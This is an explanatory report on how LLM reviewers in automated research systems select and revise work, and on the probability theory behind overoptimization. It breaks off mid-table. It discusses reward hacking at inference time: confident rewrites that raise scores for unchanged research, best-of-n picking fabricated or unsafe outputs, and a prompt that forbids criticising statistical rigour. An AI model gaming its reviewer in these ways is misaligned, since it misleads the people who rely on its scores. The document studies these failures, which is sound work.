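# Selection by AI reviewers in automated research: how candidate count, search depth and revision loops amplify reviewer error

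## How an AI reviewer decides which research survives

An automated research system uses a large language model (LLM) to do some or all of the steps in a research project: picking a question, writing and running the code for experiments, analysing the results and drafting a paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers from one system, The AI Scientist, cost about $15 each, and that another system, FARS, finished 100 papers in 228 hours.

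People cannot read at that rate, so the builders of these systems have language models do much of the reading too. An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads a research idea, an experiment or a paper and returns a score, a critique or a decision. When the system uses that review to decide what to keep, a paper can survive because it is good or because the reviewer rated it too highly. The number of papers that survive because of reviewer error depends on how accurate the reviewer is and how selective the system is.

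### One project from idea to review

A user asks a hypothetical system for research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The system's design mostly follows The AI Scientist, which *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes in detail.

The system begins by writing twenty short proposals. In one, the hypothesis is that classifiers recognise water birds by the water behind them, and that blurring the backgrounds during training would fix this. The same model scores the proposals for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature to remove any that repeat earlier work. The bird proposal scores highest, and the system never runs experiments on the other nineteen.

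Next the system writes code for a first test, runs it, and writes variants of any code that ran without errors. A language model compares the variants' metrics and plots and picks which ones to develop further. Suppose one variant shows a gain of four percentage points in accuracy, and a near-identical variant with a different random seed shows none. The model picks the variant with the gain, the next experiments build on it, and the paper's abstract reports the four-point gain.

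The system then writes a draft. The reviewer objects that the experiments use a single dataset and that the introduction sounds tentative. The system adds a dataset, makes the introduction more assertive and sends the paper back for another review. After three rounds, the score has risen from 5 to 7. A real system, ARIS, raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision, according to Kong and colleagues. The finished paper is then graded in a final review.

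By this point a model's judgements have shaped the project at every stage, and each one has narrowed the options for later stages. The final reviewer cannot prefer any of the nineteen other ideas because no papers exist on them.

### The four jobs

An AI reviewer's grades become a means of selection when someone uses them to discard papers. Yamada and colleagues were measuring quality when they used their Automated Reviewer, which combines five LLM reviews into one verdict, to compare versions of The AI Scientist built on older and newer models. The organisers of Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI authors, used grades for selection. They had three LLM reviewers score the submissions, and only the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to human experts (*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, 2025).

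Gating a stage is a similar decision made while the work is still under way. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes four reviewer prompts that helped to shortlist ideas before experiments began. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ResearchArena, a test bed for off-the-shelf coding agents. In it, the agent reviews its own idea, experiments and paper, and has to revise whenever the score falls below a threshold. Gates on ideas are hard to check afterwards because a rejected idea produces no result to show whether rejecting it was right.

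A reviewer can also compare partial results and choose which branch of the work gets the next hours of computing. The AI Scientist makes this choice repeatedly within each stage of experiments and once more at the end of the stage, when an LLM evaluator picks the one experiment from which the next stage will start.

The reviewer's remaining job is to write the critique that guides a revision. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a rejected paper, revises its code, experiments and text, gets a new LLM review of the result and repeats the process. They compare the reviewer to the reward model in reinforcement learning because its feedback determines which weaknesses the system works on. In a comparison condition, the same reviewer scored every version but did not guide the revisions, because the revising agent worked from a fixed prompt and saw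 none of the reviews.

A reviewer that only critiques drafts still affects which research survives, because the agent could revise a draft in many ways and chooses the changes that address the critique. How much influence the reviewer has depends on the set-up. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the research agent sends five candidate questions to a reviewer, gets one critique back, and decides for itself which points to adopt.

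Gates, branch choices and critiques therefore all affect which research survives, but a final grade does so only when it decides which papers are kept. A guiding reviewer is one whose scores or critiques steer the system. A held-out reviewer is used only for evaluation, and the system has no access to it. Vats and colleagues used a separate tool, Stanford Reviewer, as their held-out reviewer. All of this happens while a system runs and leaves its models' weights unchanged, whereas a system called CycleResearcher uses reviewer scores for training.

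### How hard a system selects

The simplest procedure is best-of-n, in which the system produces n candidates (n is the candidate count), the reviewer scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The bird proposal had the highest score among 20 candidates.

Reviewer-guided tree search builds a tree of partial results and uses a model's scores to choose which branches to continue. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces its use in research to work on step-by-step reasoning. Some of the systems the paper lists grow trees of ideas (Nova, IRIS), while others keep the idea or task fixed and grow trees of code and experiments (AIDE, the second version of The AI Scientist).

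In a self-review loop, a system reviews its own draft, revises it in response, and repeats. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) describes such a loop as a function in which the next draft depends only on the current draft and an LLM's review of it. More rounds of revision therefore add more of the reviewer's opinion but no new evidence about the world, unless the revising step also runs new experiments, as it does in AppliedScientist.

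Search depth is the number of successive selection or revision steps, each starting from what survived the previous one. Picking one of twenty drafts has a depth of one, while revising a single draft five times has a depth of five. The acceptance rule also affects what survives. A system may keep only the top candidate, keep every candidate above a threshold, or accept a revision only when the score goes up.

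These settings together determine selection strength, which is how far the procedure shifts the survivors' scores above those of unselected candidates. If the average draft scores 5 and the average survivor 7, the shift is two points. A large candidate count does not guarantee a large shift, because a gate that passes ninety of a hundred ideas hardly selects at all.

### What reviewers get wrong

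The reviewer's score should track target quality, meaning the soundness and value of the research. Nobody can measure target quality directly, so every study uses a proxy. Yamada and colleagues checked their reviewer against acceptance decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Hatzel and colleagues compared LLM scores with those of human reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues inspected code and logs. Reviewer error is the difference between the score and target quality, and selection affects its components differently.

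Review noise is the part of reviewer error that changes when the same reviewer scores the same paper again. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation of a model's scores for the same paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging several reviews reduces this noise.

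Averaging repeated reviews does not reduce persistent error, which recurs when a paper is reviewed again. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose models over each paper three times. The repeat runs found no additional errors, though Litvak did not vary the models' randomness settings, which might have changed the result.

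A different reviewer may catch errors that the first one always misses. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed are an example of shared error, which is persistent error that different reviewers have in common. All seven were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged the omission. The test counted missed errors but not false alarms.

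Reviewers can also share an error that raises scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 504 papers in a confident style and a cautious style, keeping the content the same. Each of the six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0.

Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of LLM reviewers disagree less than human committees did at the NeurIPS conference, and that agreement is especially high within one family of models. It treats this as a sign that LLM committees measure paper quality more reliably. But low disagreement only shows that review noise is small, since two models can agree perfectly when both overlook the same deleted sentence.

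Whether a reviewer's persistent error affects which papers are selected can depend on the selection procedure. When three agents in ResearchArena scored the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69. If a harsh reviewer lowers every score equally, the ranking stays the same, and so does the winner of a best-of-n. With a fixed threshold, however, these two reviewers would pass very different numbers of papers. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM-written papers won 66% of their pairings with human-written ones. If part of that margin is bias, it matters when machine papers compete with human papers, but it largely cancels when a system ranks only its own drafts.

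### What "amplified error" can mean

The claim that selection amplifies reviewer error can mean at least three things: selection makes scores overstate the survivors' quality by more, raises the share of flawed papers among the survivors, or lowers the survivors' actual quality. People easily confuse these, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In a hypothetical example, 99% of a system's drafts are sound. Half of these are minor, with a true quality of 4, and half are substantial, with a true quality of 6. The reviewer scores each sound draft one point too high or too low, with equal chance. The remaining 1% of drafts rest on fabricated results and have a true quality of 2, but the reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gives them an 8. The system keeps the draft with the highest score.

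| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the draft kept | Average true quality | Chance that it rests on fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.03 | 4.97 | 1% |
| 10 | 6.99 | 5.57 | 10% |
| 100 | 7.63 | 3.46 | 63% |

When the system selects from ten drafts instead of producing one, the gap between score and quality grows from almost nothing to 1.4 points. This gap is score inflation, the amount by which a selected paper's score overstates its target quality because the system selected on that score. Fabrication also becomes ten times as common among the selected papers. Average quality still rises, so a user who takes the highest-scoring of ten drafts is better off than one who takes the first draft, provided that the user does not take the score of 7 at face value. With a hundred drafts, quality falls below its level with one draft. This is overoptimization, which is selection beyond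 the point at which target quality begins to fall.

Without the fabricated drafts, quality doesn't fall at any number of candidates. Scores climb towards 7, quality climbs towards 6, and inflation, the gap between them, settles at one point. So scores can become steadily less trustworthy while the papers get better. Whether quality eventually falls depends on whether the reviewer rates some bad drafts above the good ones, and whether the system produces enough drafts to include them.

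In the style experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident rewrites above the original papers. A system that revised papers to raise its scores from such reviewers would get higher scores for unchanged research, making the scores less accurate without making the research worse. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that after a single LLM rewrite of 60 conference papers, scores rose more often than they fell for every reviewer model tested. Scores can also rise because the research improved. Vats and colleagues count 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution as resolved after their system revised code and ran further experiments.

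Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring actual quality. They compared reviews of the manuscript alone with artifact-aware reviews, in which the reviewer also inspected code, logs and raw results. The artifact-aware scores averaged 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, depending on which agent had written the papers, so the manuscript-only scores were evidently too high. But different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, and the comparison did not vary selection strength, so it does not show whether stronger selection would have widened the gap, let alone made the papers worse.

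### Where the reviewer has the last word

In some fields, a check more reliable than a model's opinion decides which research survives. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks such checks, with formal verifiers at the top and model opinion in the bottom band. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically. FunSearch, which has produced new mathematical results, runs each program its language model proposes through an automatic evaluator. With checks like these, generating more candidates mostly increases the chance of a real success, because a bad candidate is unlikely to outscore a good one.

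These checks cover only part of research. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, and no test suite can establish that a question was worth asking. Where these checks don't apply, the main one available is the model's own judgement, which can be poor. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow's developers, who found that GPT-4, evaluating its own work in their chemistry agent, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

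Selecting on an LLM reviewer's score is riskiest in work of this second sort, because there is no later test to catch a mistake the reviewer misses. Conceptual and theoretical research is often of this sort, as is part of the research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. For example, no present experiment can confirm an argument that a safety method would still work in a model far more capable than any existing one.

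## How much selection published research systems apply

Newer research systems leave more choices to a model than older ones. According to Kong and colleagues, most systems built in 2024 ran straight through from an idea to a paper, while those of 2025 and 2026 add search, shared memory and explicit critique. The systems' documentation shows where a model chooses, what it looks at and often how many candidates it has. These settings produce the selection strength, but the documentation rarely reports how far the choices raise the survivors' scores.

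The AI Scientist's prompts, search budgets and many of its scores are public, so a reader can follow its choices one at a time.

### How The AI Scientist picks ideas

One version of the system extends a code template that people supply, and the other writes its code from scratch. Yamada and colleagues gave the template version one or two seed ideas per run and had it generate 50 more. For each idea, the model writes a title, an experimental plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. It can revise the idea over three rounds of reflection. Under a separate prompt, it then searches the literature for up to ten rounds and discards the idea if it overlaps too much with earlier work.

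The model proposes and rates each idea in the same response, so it reviews its own work. In the paper's case study, the model gave an idea for changing diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step) 9 for interest and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, despite instructions to rate cautiously and realistically. If most ideas get ratings like these, the ratings are of little use for choosing between them.

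The published settings include no cut-off for the ratings. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, 81 of 154 ideas became complete papers. The other 73 include every idea lost to the novelty check, crashes or documents that failed to compile, so low ratings can account for only some of them. The results suggest that, although each run had fifty ideas, the reviewer's ratings eliminated few of them.

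The version without a template drops the ratings. For each proposal, the model writes a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, experiments and risks, and it refines the proposal after searching the literature.

### Four stages of experiments

This second version also replaces a single line of experiments with a tree. Each node contains one experiment's script, results and plots, along with models' comments on them. The search runs in four stages, which get a prototype working, tune settings such as the learning rate, carry out the main research plan, and finally run ablations, which change or remove one component to see what it contributes.

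The same cycle repeats within each stage. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and code for a node, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, it plots the results, and a vision-language model critiques the plots. The system also marks the node as buggy if a plot is misleading or lacks a legend. It then picks several nodes to build on, including some buggy ones. To choose among the working nodes, GPT-4o compares their performance metrics, their training dynamics (how the model's error changed during training) and the quality of their plots. The system then gives each chosen node a child that repairs it or tries to improve on it.

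In an earlier account of the system, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) trace this design to AIDE, a machine-learning engineering tool that also searches a tree of programs. AIDE chooses nodes by a single number, such as accuracy on validation data. The AI Scientist instead has a language model weigh the numbers together with the plots and training curves. This suits open-ended research, where no single metric measures success, but a misread plot can change which experiment continues.

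For the papers that the developers sent to a workshop, the search had a budget of 57 nodes, with 21 in the prototype stage and 12 in each of the other three stages. Runs that compared different underlying models had 64 to 72 nodes. The number of real alternatives is smaller, because some nodes crash and others only repair an earlier one. The chance of choosing a buggy node to repair was 20% in the model comparisons and 100% in the workshop runs. At 100%, the search presumably turns to a working node only when it has no repairable one left, which leaves fewer choices to GPT-4o.

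The LLM evaluator picks the root, or starting node, of each later stage from all the nodes at the ends of branches. It does this three times before the ablations begin, and all experiments after each choice descend from the chosen node.

The paper gives two different rules for leaving the tuning stage. In the methods section, the stage ends when training has stabilised and the code has run on at least two datasets. In the supplement, it ends when the code beats a baseline on metrics that the language model defined right after writing the idea. The supplement's rule selects much more strongly for positive results, since the system keeps trying variants until one beats the baseline or the budget runs out.

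The system repeats experiments with different random seeds to guard against lucky results. According to Yamada and colleagues (2025), it runs these repeats at the end of each stage, on the experiments already selected as best. The repeats can correct the size of the reported gain, but they come too late to change which experiment was selected. In the water-bird example, they would probably have shrunk the four-point gain after the system had abandoned the other variant. The prompt that asks a model to find the biggest problem with an experiment also includes the instruction to "never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that the system will deal with that later.

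In one run printed in the supplement, a model misread the evidence while testing a method meant to stop classifiers from relying on misleading cues such as colour. The node chosen as the best of the third stage compares three variants of the method with standard training on three datasets. Every method, including standard training, scored 100% on two of the datasets, so only the remaining dataset could distinguish them. There, a variant called Multi-Scale did worst, with 71% accuracy on the hardest group of images against 81% for standard training. Yet the model's summary of the plots described Multi-Scale as "improving robustness". The node's record contains both the correct numbers and this mistaken summary, and doesn't show which influenced the evaluator.

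### Writing and grading the paper

After the last stage, a model writes the manuscript in one pass and revises it over several rounds of reflection. In each round it receives formatting warnings from a program that checks the document's code, and comments on the figures and captions from a vision-language model. The model is also prompted to consider whether the writing is rigorous and whether the text invents any details. These rounds add search depth, but each new draft replaces the last without being scored or compared with it, so the system has no way to reject a worse draft.

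The Automated Reviewer, which the developers consider about as accurate as human reviewers, evaluates only finished papers. One model, o4-mini, writes all five reviews from identical prompts and then combines them in the role of a conference's area chair. Repeating the review therefore reduces noise but not persistent error. The verdict does not go back into the system, so the reviewer grades papers without selecting any.

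A user could still select on its scores by running the system many times and keeping the top paper. The published scores for the template version with Claude Sonnet 3.5 show how far that would shift the result:

| Topic | Finished papers | Average score | Top score | Shift from keeping only the top paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 37 | 2.97 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| Grokking (sudden, late gains in generalisation) | 25 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
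| Language models | 19 | 2.89 | 3.0 | 0.11 |

The largest batch does not give the largest shift. Choosing the best of the 19 language-model papers would hardly count as selection, because almost all of them already had the top score. A candidate count is therefore a poor measure of selection strength unless the developers also publish the spread of the candidates' scores.

### People chose the workshop papers

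The developers submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, and people made the main choices. Two papers came from a shared pool of 25 ideas and one from a pool of 136 ideas for applied research. The system attempted the experiments 8, 6 and 16 times for the three chosen ideas, and people kept one attempt for each. They then picked one write-up per paper, from 24, 7 and 6 write-ups respectively.

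Their criteria differed from a reviewer's overall score. They kept ideas that fitted the workshop's theme and seemed feasible for a language model. They dropped experiments whose code failed or did not faithfully test the hypothesis. The Automated Reviewer cannot check the code against the hypothesis because it reads only the manuscript. Among the write-ups, they looked for working citations, visible figures and the right length.

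Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That supports their claim that the system wrote each paper without human edits. But it doesn't make the three papers typical of the system's output, since a reader who picked one of the 37 write-ups at random might have found a broken citation or a missing figure. The workshop's verdict on the three papers also can't measure how well selection by a language model works, because people made the most important choices.

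In the applied paper, people chose among 158 candidates across three steps (136 ideas, 16 attempts and 6 write-ups), and the final write-up competed with only five others. Multiplying the three counts, which gives 13,056 combinations, would overstate the selection because the system never ran experiments on the ideas that people had rejected.

### Systems that revise until a reviewer approves

Other systems revise a single candidate instead of comparing several. *ScientistTwo* (2026) pairs the agent that produces each stage's output with a critic agent. The critic accepts the output or calls in another agent to improve it, and a simulated peer review later guides revisions to the draft. Each rejection by the critic adds a step of search depth and gives the system another chance to satisfy the critic.

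The self-review gates in ResearchArena work in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues found that these loops took up an almost negligible share of the running time, most of which went to experiments. The researchers ran each of three agents three times on each of 13 topics and released all 117 papers with their code and logs, without selecting between runs. Readers can see the weak papers as well as the strong ones, although each paper's early ideas and drafts had already passed the agent's own gate.

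*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) uses a paper-writing prompt in which five agents independently review a set of changes. The agent in charge assesses their findings, another agent makes the corrections, and the whole manuscript later goes through the same process. The prompt also instructs the agents to stop and document the problem if they find a mistake that invalidates the results. All five reviewers read the same manuscript, so they add opinions on one paper without giving the system other candidates to choose from.

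In *EviGraph* (2026), the reviewer looks only for weaknesses in the writing and must treat the system's validated record of evidence as authoritative. The system releases a draft only if the reviewer lists no issues and a separate check can trace every substantive claim and reported value. If a blocking issue remains after the maximum number of rounds, the run returns "Incomplete" instead of a paper. A wrong result in the evidence record might still get through, because the reviewer takes that record as given.

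### Systems that compare ideas or drafts

Selection among ideas looks more like best-of-n. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), a system that tries to improve a metric produces up to six ideas in a round of exploration. It makes six plans for searching the literature, reads the papers it finds and drafts an idea from each plan. A model prompted as a strict reviewer then scores every idea from 0 to 1 on two axes. The reviewer is instructed not to predict how much an idea will improve the metric, which is left to the experiment. The agents that generate and score ideas all run on deepseek-v4-pro, so the reviewer may well share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the ideas.

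Google's AI Co-Scientist ranks research hypotheses in a tournament instead of relying on a separate score for each. As in best-of-n, a judge that is equally harsh on every candidate doesn't change the ranking, but a preference for confident wording would still help some hypotheses beat others.

Agent Laboratory searches over versions of the research report. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sequence of literature review, experiments and report writing, with the writing done by a module called paper-solver. Because the report is written after the experiments are over, the search can repeatedly reward changes in how the report presents its results. The reviewer's preferences affect only the report in progress, whereas training CycleResearcher on reviewer scores changes the model that will write future papers.

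*FARS* (2026) reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an external automated tool that reviews manuscripts, gave 165 papers from Analemma's FARS system an average score of 5.00 out of 10, against 2.74 for 110 papers from other systems. That comparison depends on which papers each developer chose to release. FARS's real lead is larger than it looks if the other developers published only their best work, but part of the lead would come from selection if Analemma had discarded more weak papers before release. To interpret the averages, readers need to know how many papers each developer discarded.

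A score threshold for finished papers, like the one at Agents4Science, can reject a much larger share of papers from one system than from another. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford tool on papers from several systems, 8 of 39 papers from Claude Code scored 6 or higher, compared with 1 of 102 from FARS and none of 39 from Kimi Code.

### What developers disclose about the rest

The table compares the systems and steps with the clearest documentation. A candidate count of one means the system revises a single piece of work instead of choosing among several candidates.

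| System and step | Who selects or reviews, and how | Candidate count | Search depth | What readers can learn about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist with a template, ideas | The model rates its own ideas and checks their novelty | About 50 per run | 3 rounds of reflection per idea | Numbers of ideas and finished papers, with average and top scores |
| The AI Scientist without a template, experiments | GPT-4o picks nodes to extend, and an LLM evaluator picks each new root | Budget of 12 to 21 nodes per stage | 4 stages, with repeated choices inside each | Mainly the best nodes of one example run in the paper, and the released workshop data |
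| The AI Scientist, workshop papers | People check fit, code and formatting | 161 ideas, 30 attempts and 37 write-ups for 3 papers | 3 steps | Counts at each step |
| ResearchArena | The agent scores its own work against a threshold | 1 at a time | 3 stages, each with a revision loop | All 117 finished papers, with code and logs |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, writing prompt | Five agents critique the changes and then the manuscript | 1 | Repeated corrections | No rival manuscripts to disclose |
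| *EviGraph*, writing | A model lists issues, and a separate check traces claims | 1 | Repeated revisions up to a cap | Failed runs end as "Incomplete" |

Published code often shows a system's settings, but readers need the execution trace, the log of what the system did, to see which candidates a particular run discarded. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release their code, while only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Two coders also judged whether each system discloses how it selected its results, and they agreed on this less often than on whether a system had released its code and data. If trained readers disagree about whether a paper discloses its selection, an ordinary reader has little chance of working out how many failed attempts went unreported alongside a success.

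A full trace could show that a reviewer picked one experiment from twelve and how much higher it scored than the others, but not whether the choice improved the research. Finding that out would require judging the rejected experiments as carefully as the winner, or running the same system with weaker selection and comparing the papers.

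## What probability theory predicts as the number of candidates grows

Probability theory can link the number of candidates to the winner's quality, given some assumptions about the reviewer's errors. The number alone doesn't show whether picking the highest-scoring of, say, fifty drafts improves the research. Under the most convenient assumptions, a larger pool always gives a better winner on average, but under others the winner's average quality peaks and then falls as the pool grows, sometimes below that of a draft picked at random. Which of these happens depends mostly on how the reviewer errs on the drafts it scores highest.

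### The optimizer's curse

Even if a reviewer's errors average zero on every draft, the highest-scoring draft's score will tend to be too high, because a draft is more likely to win when the reviewer's error on it is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

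Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased.

The shortfall shrinks when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for equally spaced true values. When neighboring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected shortfall is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original paper showed the shortfall shrinking much faster, to 0.22 at a spacing of one standard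 deviation.

When a research system writes many versions of the same paper, the versions may be nearly equal in quality. If they were exactly equal, the winner's lead would be all luck. A system that compares very different ideas has more real differences in quality to find.

### How much of the winner's lead is quality

In a simple model, a draft's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its target quality and E is the reviewer's error. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E, the scores have standard deviation σ_S, where σ_S² = σ_Q² + σ_E².

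Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the highest of n scores therefore exceeds the mean score by σ_S·m_n.

The correlation r between score and quality determines how much of that excess is real. Since the error is independent of quality, r = σ_Q/σ_S. For normal variables, a draft that scores x points above average has an expected quality r²·x above average. Best-of-n chooses on scores alone, so the same rule applies to the winner:

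- Quality gain = r²·σ_S·m_n, which equals r·σ_Q·m_n
- Score inflation = (1 − r²)·σ_S·m_n

With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of scores is twice that of quality (σ_Q), and on average three quarters of the gap between the winner's score and the mean score is error. The table gives the results in units of σ_Q.

| Drafts (n) | m_n | Winner's score above average | Quality gain | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
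| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

In this model, score inflation grows without limit as the number of drafts increases, but the winner's expected quality also keeps rising. Each additional draft adds less quality than the one before, and doubling the quality gain from ten drafts would take nearly 600 drafts.

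A more accurate reviewer often achieves the same gain with fewer drafts. At r = 0.8, the best of ten drafts is 1.23 units better than average, almost as good as the best of a hundred at r = 0.5, and the reviewer's score overstates its quality by only 0.69. Averaging repeated reviews also raises r, but only up to a limit, because errors that persist across reviews don't average out.

The r² rule can also be used to correct the winning score. If the drafts average 5 and the winner has an 8, a user who knows r is 0.5 should expect a quality of 5.75. Smith and Winkler's paper likewise uses a Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of that article. If the reviewer is equally accurate on every draft, the correction changes the expected quality but not which draft wins. If some drafts get noisier reviews than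 others, their scores need a larger correction, and the winner can change.

### A flaw in one draft out of a hundred

The normal model gives a reassuring result because it assumes that reviewer error is independent of quality. The fabricated drafts in the earlier example violated this assumption because they had low quality and large positive errors. Adding similar drafts to the normal model shows how much the reassuring result depends on the assumption.

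Suppose 1% of a system's drafts report tests of a classifier on images from its training set. The reviewer misses the mistake, and the impressive results raise these drafts' scores by four standard deviations (4σ_S). Because the results are worthless, we assume the quality of these drafts is 3σ_Q below average. The other 99% follow the normal model with r = 0.5.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that the pool holds a flawed draft | Chance that a flawed draft wins | Winner's average quality, in σ_Q |
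|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 60% | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | over 99% | −3.0 |

With n drafts, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If there is a flawed draft, the reviewer usually selects it, because the best of a hundred sound drafts is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The quality of the selected draft peaks at seven or eight drafts, and by about thirty the benefit of selection is gone, even though the reviewer's average accuracy hasn't changed.

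*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves more general results for a two-step procedure. A safety model filters a language model's outputs, and the system then keeps the remaining output that scores highest on a reward model, which is trained to score outputs. A research system that gates its drafts and ranks the ones that pass has the same structure. The filter lets some bad outputs through, and the ranking can then favour them.

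If 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the chance of selecting an unsafe one reaches 99% with 500 candidates. Selecting an unsafe output also becomes nearly certain as the pool grows if only some unsafe outputs outscore the safe ones, provided there is a score cut-off that rises with the pool size and meets two conditions. The number of unsafe candidates above it must keep growing, and the expected number of safe candidates above it must fall to zero.

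Wachi and colleagues also construct cases in which a low average error does not prevent failure. If a share ε of outputs has the error, then with at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) candidates, the selected output is bad with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error on one output in a thousand, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of selecting a bad one. Making the error rarer lowers the average error of both models towards zero, but a proportionally larger pool makes failure just as likely as before.

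### Errors that change no ranking

A reviewer that is equally harsh on every draft doesn't change which draft wins. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses such a constant bias as a counterexample to the idea that wrong scores must eventually lower quality.

More generally, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that scores affect the quality of a best-of-n winner only through their ranks, so any rescaling that keeps the drafts in order leaves the winner unchanged. A reviewer that scores every draft between 6 and 7 can therefore select as well as one that uses the whole scale.

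To work with ranks, replace each score by u, the share of unselected drafts that score lower. A draft at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. Let q(u) be the average quality of drafts at rank u. All n drafts fall below rank u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), and the winner's expected quality is

V(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the formula puts nearly all its weight on the highest ranks. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of reviewer scores nearly half the time. It then matters much less how well the reviewer orders ordinary drafts than whether it gives its highest scores to good ones.

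Developers can therefore learn little about large pools from small trials. Gui and colleagues prove that, in a pool of n candidates, an error affecting only the top share δ of ranks changes the winner's expected quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. If a reviewer's scores are wrong only in the top 0.1%, the effect in a pool of ten is at most 1% of that range, too small for most trials to detect. In a pool of 1,000, it could be as much as 63%. A developer who finds that quality rises steadily up to ten candidates can't assume it will keep rising in larger pools.

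### How far selection moves the output

The same density shows how much the selected drafts can differ from the unselected ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over the selected drafts, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection made each one more likely. For best-of-n, it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

a bound that Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues.

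Selection multiplies a draft's probability by at most n, because a draft can win only if it is among the n candidates. The KL divergence of the selected drafts from the unselected ones is therefore at most log n. Only a draft at the very top rank gets the full factor of n, while a draft at rank u, on a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, gets n·u^(n−1). Averaging over the winners lowers the bound to log n − (n − 1)/n, where the subtracted term is close to 1 for a large pool. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.40 for ten drafts, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds about 2.3, so the selected drafts diverge slowly from the unselected ones.

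Wahi uses the divergence to bound how much selection can inflate scores. If the reviewer's error always lies in a range of width M and the divergence is d, selection can increase the average error by at most M·√(d/2). For ten drafts, this bound is 0.84M. From twenty drafts onwards, the bound exceeds M and is no help, because the average error can't increase by more than M anyway.

The divergence also doesn't measure whether a change favours outputs the reviewer overrates, so a small change can raise the inflation more than a large one. In Wahi's counterexample, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the reviewer scores the second 1 and the others 0. One shift in probability towards the first output has a divergence of 0.280 and reduces the inflation. Another shift, towards the second output, has a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the inflation from 0.33 to 0.40.

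### Four possible curves

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how quality changes as selection gets stronger in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their theorem assumes that candidates come from one fixed distribution, with their scores converted to ranks, and that quality has an upper and a lower limit. It also assumes that stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher ranks, as best-of-n does. They conclude that under these conditions average quality can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

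| Name in the paper | Quality from low-scoring to high-scoring drafts | Winner's quality as the pool grows | A reviewer that could produce it |
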